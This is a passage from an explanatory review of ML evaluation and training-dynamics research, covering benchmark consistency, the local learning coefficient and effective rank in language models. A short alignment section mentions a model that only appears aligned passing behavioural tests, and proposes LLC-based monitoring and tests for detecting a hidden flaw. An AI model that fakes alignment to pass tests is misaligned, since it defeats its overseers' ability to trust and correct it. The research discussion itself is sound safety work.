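The same study gives a reason to distrust labels based on human experience, since a task that tests careful reasoning in a person may test something else in a model. Across 19 kinds of question, those that were harder for people tended to be easier for models, with a rank correlation of −0.64. People made the most mistakes in logical deduction, which models almost always got right, while models had trouble counting objects.

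### Being right every time

A benchmark can measure the right ability and still miss how dependably a model uses it. If a model is right on 97% of single tries and its errors are independent, it will be right on all of five tries with probability

0.97⁵ ≈ 0.86

A score of 97% means something different to a person who asks one question than to a company that runs the same task all day.

Kelly and colleagues designed their benchmark to measure this. It has 136 groups of four closely related questions, which differ in details such as names or layout. Each of 18 models answered every question six times. From these answers the researchers estimated how often a model would answer a question correctly four times out of four, and how often it would do so for all four questions in a group, which takes 16 correct answers. The table shows the averages for the five best models, next to the rates expected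 if every try had an independent 97% chance of success.

| Requirement | Expected if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| One try at one question | 97% | 97% |
| Four tries at the same question | 89% | 96% |
| Four tries at each of four related questions | 61% | 86% |

The measured 86% matches the result for five independent tries only by coincidence, because the requirement was 16 correct answers. Real errors are not independent, since a model that misreads a picture once will often misread it again, so its errors are concentrated on a few questions. GPT-6.2 Astra is an extreme case. It was right on 97.8% of single tries and would be right four times out of four on 97.5% of the questions, so nearly all its errors came from about 2% of the questions, which it got wrong every time.

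Errors on related questions, however, were close to independent. If Gemini 4 Carbon's failures on the four questions in a group had been independent, it would have passed 77.4% of the groups, and it passed 80.5%. Failing to count the mugs in one picture was only a weak sign that a model would fail on the next. The earlier estimate for multi-step jobs also assumed independent errors. That assumption is more plausible for a series of different steps than for one step repeated.

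A single score can't show whether a model always fails the same questions or fails at random. Suppose one model always fails the same 10% of questions, and another has a 10% chance of failing any question on each try. Both score 90%, but if each question is asked four times, the first model gets 90% of the questions right every time and the second only 66%. Taking the most common of several answers would help the second model but not the first. Asking a different model may not help either, because models often fail on the same question. In one group of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version.

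The consistency score also has validity problems. It counts refusals as failures, so it partly measures caution. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 63.0% but would have scored 67.4% without its refusals and a few other failures to answer. Kelly and colleagues selected questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong, so error rates on ordinary easy questions are probably lower.

The results also don't show that people are more consistent than models, because the researchers didn't ask people to repeat the questions or answer the variants. Four people attempted the original question in each group, and the researchers kept only groups where at least three of them succeeded. Even on those questions, people were right 90.8% of the time, less often than the best models on a single try.

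## The local learning coefficient: measuring the volume of low-loss solutions

The local learning coefficient (LLC) describes a model's weights, whereas loss and benchmark scores depend only on its outputs. The LLC measures how much room there is near the trained weights for others that work almost as well. If there is a lot of room, the weights don't need to be precise, and in that sense the network has found a simple solution.

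The local learning coefficient comes from singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models in which different weights can give the same function. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) adapted the measure to individual trained networks and proposed a way to estimate it.

### How fast the low-loss volume shrinks

Suppose training has reached a minimum of the loss, and we permit the loss to exceed that minimum by up to ε. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights that meet this condition. As ε gets smaller, the volume shrinks roughly as

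V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ

where c is a constant and the exponent λ is the LLC. Some minima also need a factor that depends on the logarithm of ε, but it changes much more slowly than ε^λ.

Four simple loss functions show what the exponent measures. Each has a minimum loss of zero.

- L = w². The loss is below ε when w lies between −√ε and √ε. That is a length of 2ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2.
- L = w⁴. The limits are now −ε^(1/4) and ε^(1/4), so λ is 1/4.
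- L = w₁² + w₂². The low-loss region is a disc with radius √ε and area πε, so λ is 1.
- L = w₁², where a second weight w₂ has no effect and can take any value from −1 to 1. The region is a strip with area 4ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2.

| Loss | Size of region at ε = 0.01 | Size at ε = 0.0001 | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 0.20 | 0.020 | 1/2 |
| w⁴ | 0.63 | 0.20 | 1/4 |
| w₁² + w₂² | 0.031 | 0.00031 | 1 |
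| w₁², with w₂ free | 0.40 | 0.040 | 1/2 |

The lowest loss is the same in all four cases, but cutting ε a hundredfold shrinks the region by a factor of about 3 for w⁴ and 100 for the disc. Each time we halve a small permitted error, specifying the weights takes λ more bits. A weight that affects the loss quadratically adds 1/2 to λ, one with a quartic effect adds 1/4, and an unused weight adds nothing.

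### Why the number of weights and the curvature are not enough

In classical statistical models, every setting of the weights gives a different function, and the loss curves upward in every direction around a minimum. The LLC is then d/2 at every minimum, where d is the number of weights, so it can't distinguish between solutions.

Neural networks don't fit this description. Their weights can usually change in some directions without changing the function, so λ is below d/2 and can differ from one minimum to another. A network with more weights can even have a lower λ. λ can be calculated exactly for deep linear networks, which only multiply their input by one matrix after another. When Lau and colleagues generated such networks with 2 to 800 hidden layers, λ tended to fall with depth, although the deeper networks had more weights.

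Curvature can change without changing λ. If the loss is 100w² instead of w², the low-loss region is ten times narrower at every ε, but it shrinks at the same rate, so λ is still 1/2. Two losses can also have the same Hessian but different values of λ. At the origin, w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ and w₁²w₂⁴ both have a Hessian of zero, but the first has an LLC of 1/2 and the second 1/4. Some older measures use the logarithm of the Hessian's determinant, which is undefined if any direction has zero curvature.

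The LLC also avoids the rescaling objection to flatness. In the earlier example with two weights, it is 1/2 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), although the trace differs fiftyfold. Lau and colleagues prove that the LLC stays the same under any smooth, reversible change of the weights that leaves the loss the same. Such a change multiplies volumes near the minimum by a factor between two fixed positive numbers, so it can change c but not the exponent. This invariance holds only in the limit of very small ε, because the volume at any fixed ε does change.

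This invariance has a cost. Those two settings respond very differently to the same step of fine-tuning, and the LLC can't show the difference.

### The trade-off between loss and volume

Watanabe's theory is about Bayesian learning, which doesn't choose one setting of the weights but spreads probability over all of them according to how well they explain the data. A region gets more probability if its loss is lower, but also if it contains more low-loss weights. After n examples, the two effects combine into the region's free energy:

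F ≈ n × L + λ log n

L is the lowest loss in the region, and the region with the lowest free energy gets most of the probability.

Suppose one solution has a loss of 0.50 and an LLC of 10, and another has a loss of 0.49 and an LLC of 50. With 10,000 examples, their free energies are about 5,092 and 5,361, so a Bayesian learner favors the simpler solution despite its higher loss. With 100,000 examples, they are about 50,115 and 49,576, so it favors the more complex one. The preference switches at about 43,000 examples. In the same theory, the learner's expected excess loss on new data is about λ/n, so simpler solutions also generalize better.

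Developers train networks by gradient descent, which follows a single path through the weights. Lau and colleagues suspect that gradient descent also favors solutions with a low LLC, but the proof covers only Bayesian learning.

### How to estimate it

Nobody can compute the volume directly in a space with millions of dimensions. The estimator of Lau and colleagues instead lets the weights wander randomly near the trained network and measures how much the loss rises on average:

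estimate = nβ × (average loss while wandering − loss of the trained network)

Here β = 1/log n sets how strongly the loss limits the weights' random movement. If the loss is w^k, this movement settles into a distribution with an average loss of 1/(k × nβ), so the estimate is 1/k. This gives the correct values of 1/2 for w² and 1/4 for w⁴.

The procedure, called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, has five steps:

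1. Start from the trained weights w* and record their loss.
2. Draw a small random batch of data, record the loss on it and calculate its gradient.
3. Change the weights by (s/2) × [γ(w* − w) − nβ × gradient], plus random noise with variance s. The gradient moves the weights downhill, γ pulls them back toward w*, and the noise pushes them around.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the loss has stopped rising, and discard everything up to that point.
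5. Continue for a while, average the recorded losses and put the average into the formula.

The user has to choose the step size s, the pull strength γ and the number of steps, and a bad choice can ruin the estimate.

| Setting | If it is too low | If it is too high |
|---|---|---|
| Step size s | The loss is still rising at the end, and the estimate is too low | Numerical errors make the estimate too high or crash the calculation |
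| Number of steps | The loss is still rising, and the estimate is too low | Only computing time is wasted |
| Pull γ | The weights escape to a region of lower loss, and the estimate can be negative | The samples reflect the pull and not the loss |

Lau and colleagues consider the step size the most important choice. To check it, they borrow an acceptance test from an older sampling method, which compares each step with what an error-free sampler would do. They recommend an average acceptance probability of 0.90 to 0.95, and a low value is a sign of numerical error. Even a slow upward drift in the loss can mean the estimate is far too low. In their experiments with known answers, they discarded the first 90% of each run.

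Those experiments used 545 randomly generated deep linear networks, each with between about a thousand and 100 million weights. The estimates were close to the exact values across this range, but these networks are much simpler than a transformer, for which nobody knows the true LLC.

Lau and colleagues also trained ResNet18, an image classifier, on small photographs. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum (which carries part of each training step into the next) all led to higher test accuracy and a lower estimated LLC. The training loss reached zero in most of these runs, so it could not have distinguished them. This is good evidence that the LLC can capture something that the training loss misses, although it comes from one network and one dataset.

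### Stages in the training of two transformers

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2025) estimated the LLC throughout the training of two small transformers. They divided training into stages at the points where the estimate levelled off, then looked for changes in the models during each stage.

One model, with about 50,000 parameters, learned to do linear regression. Each input was a sequence of pairs (x, y) in which y was a weighted sum of the numbers in x, plus noise. The weights in the sum differed between sequences, so the model had to infer them from the earlier pairs to predict the next y. This is an example of in-context learning, in which a model learns from its input without any change to its own weights.

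| Training steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC estimate | Change in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | Learns the best guess that ignores the earlier pairs |
| 1,000 to 40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | Learns to use the earlier pairs |
| 40,000 to 126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | Gets worse on unusually large inputs |
| 126,000 to 320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | Gets worse still on such inputs |
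| 320,000 to 500,000 | −0.03 | +3.6 | None found |

Between steps 40,000 and 320,000, the loss fell by 0.12, less than 5% of its total fall, while the LLC estimate fell by 56, a third of what it had gained. Random variation can't explain the drop in the LLC estimate, since repeated estimates had a standard deviation of only about 4.

During this period, many weights in the model's final layer normalization went to zero. Layer normalization rescales the numbers that pass through a network, and a weight of zero switches one dimension off. The model's output came to depend on only a handful of dimensions, so many of its other weights no longer affected the output. Hoogland and colleagues think this explains part of the fall in the estimate. The same collapse later spread to earlier layers.

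The model kept improving on typical inputs while it got worse on inputs several times larger than those in its training data. Someone watching only the loss would have seen a slight improvement. The LLC estimate could be used to detect that the model was changing, but not to judge whether the change was good. A lower LLC went with better generalization in the image network, but with worse performance on the larger inputs here.

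The other model was a language model with two layers and about 3 million parameters. It first learned which token tends to follow which, then common sequences of three or four tokens. In the next two stages it developed an induction circuit, a mechanism that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts what followed it. Once the rare name "Dursley" had appeared, for example, the model could complete it the next time. The LLC estimate rose by 26.4 in the first stage and 22.5 in the second, then fell by 1.6 in the third and rose by 8.6 in the fourth.

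Similar stages appeared when Hoogland and colleagues repeated the training from five random starting points. In the regression model, the loss clearly showed two of the four stage boundaries, while the trace of the Hessian and the largest curvature revealed only one. The boundaries depend on how much one smooths the estimates and how flat a stretch must be to count as a plateau. Hoogland and colleagues describe their evidence as suggestive and did not test whether changes in the LLC cause changes in the model. The theory defines the LLC only at a minimum of the loss, but most of these estimates come from models that were still learning.

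### Compressing the Pythia models

If many nearby weights work almost as well as the trained ones, it should be possible to store the weights less precisely. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) tested this on Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Pythia is a family of open language models trained on the same text in the same order.

They rounded every weight to one of a limited number of evenly spaced values, a form of compression called quantization, and looked for the coarsest rounding that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. For each model, the number of values needed rose almost in a straight line with the LLC estimate over much of training (R² of about 0.98), although the researchers left some saved copies of the models out of the fits.

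The close fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because both the LLC estimate and the required number of values generally rise during training. Urdshals and colleagues note that plotting the required number against the training step gives a similar curve, so it isn't clear that the LLC predicted anything that the length of training would not. They did not compare models with the same loss, which would be a stronger test.

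Other ways of compressing or disturbing the models gave less regular results. When the researchers replaced weight matrices with products of smaller ones, the models mostly became harder to compress as the LLC rose, but for the largest model the relationship flattened late in training. Noise proportional to each weight also did more damage when the LLC was higher, while noise of a fixed size gave a more complicated pattern. The results for removing attention heads were too irregular for a comparison.

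The theory also doesn't match the numbers. For a permitted rise in loss of ε, it predicts that

bits per weight ≈ (λ/d) × log₂(1/ε)

The estimates for Pythia are in the hundreds, even for models with billions of parameters. With λ = 500, d = 6.9 billion and ε = 0.5, the formula gives less than a ten-millionth of a bit per weight, but choosing between just two values takes one bit. The formula also predicts a straight line for the number of bits, not the number of values, and the first is the logarithm of the second. The experiment supports the idea that models with a higher LLC can be compressed less, but it doesn't support the formula.

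### Why the estimates for large models are so small

Urdshals and colleagues describe their estimates as unrealistic and say that the effect of the sampling settings is not fully understood. A calculation for a single direction shows how large this effect can be. If the loss rises as ½hw², where h is the curvature, the true contribution to the LLC is 1/2. The estimator instead gives

½ × nβh / (nβh + γ)

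provided that it runs long enough. With the settings for Pythia, nβ = 30 and γ = 300, a direction with a curvature of 100 adds 0.45, but one with a curvature of 1 adds only 0.05. The estimate then depends mostly on steep directions and leaves out much of what gentle ones should contribute. It also becomes sensitive to rescaling, because rescaling changes h but not the pull.

In theory, nβ should be much larger, about 72,000 for a million examples, but sampling is unstable at such values in large models. Lau and colleagues recommend a γ of only 1 to 10. A smaller nβ and a larger γ make it possible to estimate the LLC for large transformers, but the estimates lose some of the properties that distinguish the LLC from curvature. Changes during one training run may still be informative if the settings stay the same. Comparing models of different sizes is much riskier, especially because the Pythia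 runs used different step sizes for different models.

### From memorizing to generalizing

Grokking offers a cleaner test of whether the LLC provides information that the training loss doesn't. A network that groks first memorizes its training examples and fails on new ones, then starts to generalize much later, after its training loss has fallen close to zero. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz et al., 2026) studied this in small networks that learned addition modulo a prime number. With the prime 53, for example, 50 + 10 is 7, because the count starts again from zero at 53.

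In results averaged over 100 runs, the networks quickly learned the training examples, but accuracy on held-out examples stayed low for a long time. The LLC estimate, calculated from the training data alone, rose to a peak and then fell as held-out accuracy increased sharply. Training accuracy hardly changed meanwhile, so the LLC estimate contained information about generalization that training accuracy did not.

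During the transition, though, the LLC added little information beyond the trace of the Hessian. Both peaked before the networks began to generalize and then fell together. After the transition, the LLC continued to fall while the trace began to rise. Cullen and colleagues suggest that the networks were discarding unnecessary parts of their solution while becoming more sensitive in the directions that remained.

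The study also derives exact formulas for the LLC. For a network with K hidden units and a prime p, the formula for a solution that generalizes is

λ = ½K(3p − 1)

In experiments, the estimate after training did rise in proportion to both K and p. Networks of every width learned to generalize, but wider ones had a higher LLC, so a higher LLC doesn't imply worse generalization when networks differ in size.

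The formulas don't account for the fall in the LLC during grokking. For a network that memorizes, the LLC is at most ½Kp, which is always less than the value for a solution that generalizes. But the formula for memorizing treats the first layer as fixed, so the two values describe different sets of adjustable weights and can't be compared directly. The evidence that generalizing solutions have a lower LLC in these networks therefore comes from the estimates, not the formulas.

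### Simple for a particular network

A solution with a low LLC is simple for one network architecture, but it need not be simple in any wider sense. In a 2023 critique of singular learning theory, Skalse argued that it is circular to explain a network's preference for simple functions by its preference for a low LLC. Lau and colleagues accept this point and give an example. A model with a single weight w mixes two functions:

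f = w⁸ × (simple function) + (1 − w⁸) × (random table)

The model computes the simple function, such as copying its input, at w = 1 and looks up answers in a random table at w = 0. The squared error grows quadratically near w = 1, so λ is 1/2 there. Near w = 0 the error grows as w¹⁶, so λ is 1/16 and the random table counts as the simpler solution by this measure.

Lau and colleagues call the example contrived, because a real network's weights define its internal algorithm rather than just mixing two ready-made functions. They think the LLC may correspond to a more general kind of simplicity in neural networks, but nobody has proved this.

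### Whether the LLC gives advance warning

A developer would benefit most from a measure that changes before a new ability appears. In Billa's 2026 comparison of several measures in small transformers, the LLC followed new abilities and gave no early sign of them. In the grokking experiment, the estimate peaked before the networks generalized, but a developer can recognize a peak only once the estimate has started to fall. A fall is also ambiguous, because the estimate fell in the regression model as the model grew more fragile.

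An informal test on an online forum raises a more basic doubt. Its author trained a tiny network to represent several features in two dimensions, a task in which the weights are supposed to reorganize suddenly after a long plateau. Only about a quarter of 20 runs from different random starting points showed this jump. In runs with a clean jump, the LLC estimate was higher at the jump than at random points in the same run. But when the author changed the data so that no jump occurred, the estimate drifted about three times as much over training as under the standard conditions.

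This is one person's experiment on a toy network, posted without the detail of a research paper, and about five clean jumps are few to generalize from. It also measured total drift, whereas Hoogland and colleagues looked for plateaus, so it doesn't refute their stages. But it shows why a large change in the LLC is weak evidence of a new mechanism unless we also know how much the LLC changes when none forms. Hoogland and colleagues had independent evidence of what changed in most of their stages, which makes their results more convincing than the LLC curves alone would be.

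### The case for the LLC in AI alignment

Alignment researchers want AI systems to pursue what their developers intend, even in untested situations. The underspecification that Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe makes this hard, and singular learning theory may explain which solution a network learns. If the free-energy trade-off applies to real training, a network might learn a simple shortcut instead of the intended solution, even if the shortcut has a slightly higher loss. Researchers who could measure this trade-off might be able to change the data or the training so that the network learns the intended solution.

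The LLC could also help with monitoring. Most methods for tracking a network's internal development require researchers to know what they are looking for, such as a particular circuit. Estimating the LLC requires only the weights, the loss and some data, so researchers could use sudden changes in it to decide when to inspect a model more closely. Urdshals and colleagues suggest a use in security as well. If researchers could calculate how far a dangerous ability can be compressed, they would know how much data a thief would have to copy to steal it.

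Interest in such methods comes partly from doubts about behavioral tests. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that a model that only appears to be aligned can pass these tests. They also say it is unclear whether current methods for studying those mechanisms are sufficient.

The evidence for the LLC is still far from what these uses would require. The largest model in these studies has 6.9 billion parameters and had only been pre-trained, whereas developers train frontier models much further with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Urdshals and colleagues say that their theory doesn't yet explain the abilities models gain from this later training. Computing time is a smaller obstacle, since one LLC estimate for the largest Pythia model took about three and a half hours on a single graphics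 processor.

None of these studies used the LLC to find a harmful behavior that ordinary tests had missed. Researchers could test whether this is possible by training pairs of models with the same loss and benchmark scores, giving one model in each pair a hidden flaw, and checking whether they can use the LLC to identify the flawed model.

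## Effective rank during language-model training

The LLC describes how the loss behaves around a network's weights. Effective rank is usually applied to a network's representations, and measures how many directions they spread in. Computing it requires only the network and some text, without questions or an answer key. Researchers have used it to look for changes during training that the loss doesn't show, and to study whether those changes predict a model's later abilities.

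### Counting directions

Take a small network that turns each text into four numbers, which are a point in four dimensions. To describe the spread of the points, we find the direction in which they vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on for all four. If p(i) is the share of the total variance along direction i, then

H = −Σ p(i) × ln p(i)

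effective rank = e^H

H is the entropy of the shares. If four directions each have a share of 0.25, H is 1.39 and the effective rank is 4. If the shares are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, H is 0.94 and the effective rank is about 2.6. If all the points lie on a line, the effective rank is 1. Roy and Vetterli proposed the formula in 2007, and a 2023 paper by Garrido and colleagues named the version for representations RankMe.

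The list of variances, sorted from largest to smallest, is called the spectrum. In language models it often roughly follows a power law:

variance along direction i ≈ constant × i^(−α)

The exponent α is the spectral decay rate, and a faster decay means a lower effective rank. With a rate of 1, the tenth direction has a tenth of the variance of the first, and with a rate of 2 it has a hundredth. In a space of 1,000 dimensions, these rates give effective ranks of about 180 and 5.

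Effective ranks from different papers are often not comparable because the calculation varies. Some researchers put the variances into the formula, while others use singular values, which are proportional to the square roots of the variances. For the cloud with shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the effective rank is 2.6 with variances and 3.6 with singular values. Others apply the formula to a weight matrix instead of a cloud of points, and some divide the result by its largest possible value.

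### Three phases of pre-training

In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) used RankMe to measure effective rank throughout the pre-training of OLMo-2 and Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. They ran 15,000 passages of web text through each saved copy of a model and took the last layer's representation of each passage's last token, which the model uses to predict the next one. The loss fell almost steadily, but the effective rank fell, rose and fell again.

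| Phase | Effective rank | What happened at the same time |
|---|---|---|
| Collapse | Falls quickly | The learning rate is still rising, and the model's output is repetitive |
| Expansion | Rises two- to threefold | The model's predictions increasingly match short word sequences in the training text |
| Contraction | Falls again, as variance concentrates in the leading directions | Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, rises steeply |

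Li and colleagues measured how closely the Pythia models followed their training text by comparing the models' probabilities for answers with those of a simple look-up method. The method finds the longest run of preceding tokens that also occurs in the training text and counts which tokens followed it there. In 72% of cases this run was four tokens or shorter, so a close match means the model has learned short-range statistics. The match peaked late in the expansion and then levelled off or declined slightly. Accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, improved during both the expansion and the contraction.

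The researchers reproduced the three phases in a toy linear network. The network first separates the most frequent classes, which stand in for common tokens. Its representations then spread out as it becomes more confident about these classes. The network has fewer dimensions than classes, so it has to reuse existing directions when it starts to learn the rare classes. Directions that already have a lot of variance grow fastest, which lowers the effective rank. This contraction disappeared when all classes were equally common or when the network had enough dimensions for all of them.

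This explanation involves only the loss, token frequencies and the size of the representation. If it also holds for real models, the phases need not be related to any particular ability.

### Coincidence in time

Some of the things that change during training will change together by chance, or because both depend on how much text the model has been trained on. The agreement between Pythia models of different sizes is also weaker evidence than it seems, because all of them were trained on the same text in the same order. Changes in rank and ability would probably happen at similar times across the models even if the two were unrelated.

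To predict an ability, the effective rank would have to signal an improvement before it happened, or distinguish models that will improve from others at the same stage of training. Li and colleagues did not test whether it can do either, and they describe their findings as "primarily correlational". A developer would also find it hard to tell during training which phase a model was in, because a falling rank doesn't necessarily mean that the last phase has begun. The rank of OLMo-2-7B seemed to go through another expansion and contraction late in training.

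### Variance and usefulness

A further experiment removed some directions from the representations and tested the models on SciQ, where guessing would score 25%.

| Model | All directions | Top ten removed | Only top ten kept | Only top 50 kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 83.8% | 84.9% | 22.5% | 31.8% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 95.3% | 94.3% | 19.9% | 32.6% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 97.0% | 96.6% | 15.5% | 30.8% |

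The ten directions with the most variance were nearly useless for this task on their own, and the models did almost as well without them. Li and colleagues conclude that a good measure has to cover the whole spectrum, as RankMe does, not just the leading directions.

The experiment also shows that a direction's variance can be a poor predictor of its usefulness. This is a weakness of RankMe, which weights directions by their variance and measures how evenly that variance is spread. In the example with four directions, removing the largest one leaves three with equal shares of the variance and raises the effective rank from 2.6 to 3, whether or not the removed direction was useful.

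### Rank after pre-training

Training after pre-training can raise or lower the effective rank. In an 8-billion-parameter model based on Llama 3.1, RankMe rose during fine-tuning on example answers and again during training to prefer some answers over others, but fell during reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. After 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning, the model with 16 tries per problem solved more problems from a mathematics competition than it had before, but with 256 tries it solved fewer. Li and colleagues suggest that the lower rank reflects less varied answers.

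But a higher rank isn't always better. RankMe rose during the later pre-training of OLMo-2-1B. The researchers fine-tuned each saved copy separately on two sets of conversations and had a language model compare the results on a test of instruction following. The version trained on the less suitable set won 14% of comparisons when fine-tuned from an early copy and 9% when fine-tuned from a late one. This resembles the overtraining that Springer and colleagues found, in which longer pre-training made a model worse after fine-tuning.

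### A test of whether RankMe gives warning

Billa tested whether changes in rank come before new abilities in the small transformers described earlier, using six model sizes and eight tasks, each with three levels of difficulty. A task counted as learned once accuracy was at least 50% in three saved copies in a row. Billa calculated RankMe separately for each task, from the last layer's representations of 200 examples.

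For every task and model size, RankMe dropped sharply within the first 200 to 1,000 steps and then recovered. The models learned copying, reversing, comparing, sorting and checking parity during this drop or soon after, so RankMe gave no useful warning. The models took longer to learn addition, multiplication and modular arithmetic. At the middle level of difficulty, RankMe reached its lowest point before the model learned the task in all 18 combinations of these three tasks and six model sizes. Repeating the training from three random starting points gave the same result.

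Across all difficulty levels, RankMe came first in 89% of cases for two of the larger models. The exception for each model was probably single-digit multiplication, which both learned within 900 steps.

Billa compared RankMe with four other geometric measures on the smallest model. The comparison used eight cases, because the model never learned to multiply two-digit numbers.

| Measure | Cases in which it changed first | Computing time per saved copy |
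|---|---|---|
| RankMe | 8 of 8 | 1 second |
| Highest curvature of the loss | 8 of 8, but very noisy | 1 second |
| Effective rank of gradients, by batch | 8 of 8, but noisy | 6 seconds |
| Effective rank of gradients, by example | 3 of 8 | 85 seconds |
| LLC | No distinct change | 11 seconds |

Three of the five measures came first in every case. Billa concludes that only RankMe is a reliable early sign, ranking it above the other two because its curve is smoother. The LLC estimate peaked around step 400, also before the model had learned any of the hard tasks, but Billa did not count this as a distinct change. The LLC result is also uncertain because the estimates used a pull strength of 10,000, far above the 1 to 10 that Lau and colleagues recommend.

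### What a collapse common to all tasks can predict

The collapse happened at about the same time for every task, so a developer can't use it to predict which ability will appear next. Other early events would also have come before all 18 cases. For example, no model learned one of the hard tasks at middle difficulty before step 2,600. Learning-rate warm-up ended earlier, at step 1,000, but its end isn't a sign that a model is about to learn multiplication.

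The success rate also leaves out false alarms, because it covers only tasks that a model eventually learned. RankMe collapsed for multiplication in the smallest model too, but that model never learned to multiply two-digit numbers. The problem is clearer in two Pythia models that Billa tested on logical deduction, which requires working out the order of several objects from a few clues.

| | Pythia-410M | Pythia-2.8B |
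|---|---|---|
| Lowest RankMe, at step 32 | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| Best accuracy | 28%, at step 100,000 | 50%, at step 143,000 |
| What happened | Accuracy later fell to 4% | Accuracy rose from 0% at step 10,000 to 24% at step 50,000 |

Both models went through the same collapse and recovery, but only the larger one learned the task. Billa reports a lead of about 49,000 steps for the larger model, apparently counting from the recovery at step 1,000 to step 50,000, when accuracy was 24%. Because the collapse always comes at the very start of training, the lead mostly depends on how late the model learned the task. Billa found this task by searching seven extra benchmarks for one the model learned late. On the seven original benchmarks, which were easier, RankMe did not signal learning in advance.

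The measure used to date when a model learns a task also matters, because log probability usually improves before accuracy does. In seven of nine hard cases with the 85-million-parameter model, the log probability of correct answers had completed half of its total rise by the time RankMe reached its lowest point. In the smallest model, RankMe always reached its lowest point before log probability had risen halfway. A developer who tracked the loss on the answers would therefore often have seen progress at least as early as one who tracked RankMe.

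RankMe carries some information about individual tasks. For modular arithmetic, it fell to about 2 in models of every size, which makes sense because numbers that wrap around to zero can be arranged in a circle, and a circle needs two dimensions. For multiplication, its lowest value rose with model size. The lowest values differed between easy and hard tasks, but among the hard tasks they predicted the order of learning no better than chance.

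Billa also looked for signs that the reorganization was useful. Just before the smallest model learned modular arithmetic, it answered 46% of questions correctly, while a linear classifier trained on its representations identified 79% of the answer tokens. The two numbers measure different things, and on some tasks the classifier did well even when the network's weights were random. In another experiment, freezing one of the two layers during the collapse changed how long the model took to learn addition. Freezing the first layer sped up learning in one run and slowed it in a repeat, so the experiment doesn't show that the collapse causes the later learning.

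A developer can conclude at most from the collapse and recovery that training has passed through a normal early stage. If RankMe failed to recover, that might be a sign of trouble, but this study can't test that because RankMe recovered in all its models.

### Comparing 108 finished models

A measure that gives no warning during training could still be useful for choosing between finished models. Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, using 108 models with 4 to 75 million parameters, excluding the parameters that store the vocabulary. The models differed in batch size, weight decay, learning rate and amount of training text.

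Kulkarni and colleagues mainly studied the output matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary and turns the final representation into a score for each possible next token. Earlier studies had found that some small Pythia models get worse late in training and attributed this to the matrix's low effective rank. Kulkarni and colleagues also measured the representations of the last token, which Li and colleagues studied too.

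Models whose output matrix had a higher effective rank generally had lower loss, but there were many exceptions. Among the 28-million-parameter models with a loss near 5, effective rank ranged from 40% to 80% of its maximum. The next table shows how the correlation between effective rank and loss on familiar text changes after accounting for differences in training.

| Rank correlation with loss | Output matrix | Last-token representations |
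|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | −0.70 | 0.77 |
| Adjusted for model size and amount of text | −0.21 | −0.01 |
| Adjusted for all training settings | −0.13 | −0.12 |

Without adjustment, a higher rank goes with lower loss for the output matrix but with higher loss for the representations. After adjustment for all settings, neither correlation is statistically significant. The adjustment for size and text in the middle row assumes linear effects. Adjusting for them with a fitted scaling law instead left both correlations above 0.7 in absolute value, so the last row is more informative.

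Effective rank depended strongly on how the models were trained. Larger batches raised the rank of the output matrix, but loss was lowest at intermediate batch sizes. The researchers suggest that in small batches, common tokens dominate the updates and push many rows of the matrix in similar directions. More weight decay also raised the rank, although the two smallest model sizes had the lowest loss with little weight decay. (Han and colleagues found that some attention matrices used fewer directions with more weight decay, so the effect seems to differ between parts of the network.) Lowering the learning rate to 10% of its peak instead of to zero raised both the rank and the loss.

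Runs with more training text had higher effective rank and lower loss. But the researchers also used larger batches in those runs to limit the number of training steps, and the larger batches alone might explain the higher rank.

Loss predicted performance on new text better than rank did. When Kulkarni and colleagues tested the models on code in 100 programming languages, loss on that code rose almost linearly with loss on familiar text, while models with similar losses on code had very different ranks. Neither loss nor the rank of the output matrix reliably predicted how well a model did after fine-tuning on Python code or mathematical text.

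The rank of the representations did somewhat better at predicting fine-tuned loss. It explained 7% of the variance for Python and 3% for mathematics beyond what model size, computation and amount of text explained. For mathematics, however, a higher rank went with higher loss before adjustment for the training settings (a correlation of 0.91) and with lower loss after adjustment (−0.31). Kulkarni and colleagues don't consider the pattern consistent enough to rely on.

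After quantization (rounding of the weights), the models with the lowest-rank output matrices also lost the most performance, especially at the smallest size. The correlation remained after adjustment for the training settings, but it was weak (−0.21).

### Does low rank make small models get worse?

Kulkarni and colleagues tested the explanation for the late decline of small Pythia models by training an OLMo model with the same configuration as Pythia-14M, except for one difference in how its layers are arranged. In Pythia-14M, the loss rose near the end of training as the rank of the output matrix dropped abruptly. The OLMo model showed neither change. A third model, trained on less text with small batches, ended with a much lower rank but did not get worse.

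Low rank therefore isn't enough to cause the decline. Pythia-14M's rank fell abruptly while the third model's fell gradually, so an abrupt drop could still be a sign of trouble. Both the drop and the decline might come from how Pythia arranges its layers, but the researchers haven't tested this.

### How far the studies conflict

| Study | What it measured | What it compared | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
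| Li and colleagues | Representations of the last token in web text | Saved copies from the same training run | 12 billion parameters |
| Billa | Representations of examples from each task | Saved copies from the same training run | 2.8 billion |
| Kulkarni and colleagues | Output matrix and last-token representations | Finished models with different training settings | 75 million |

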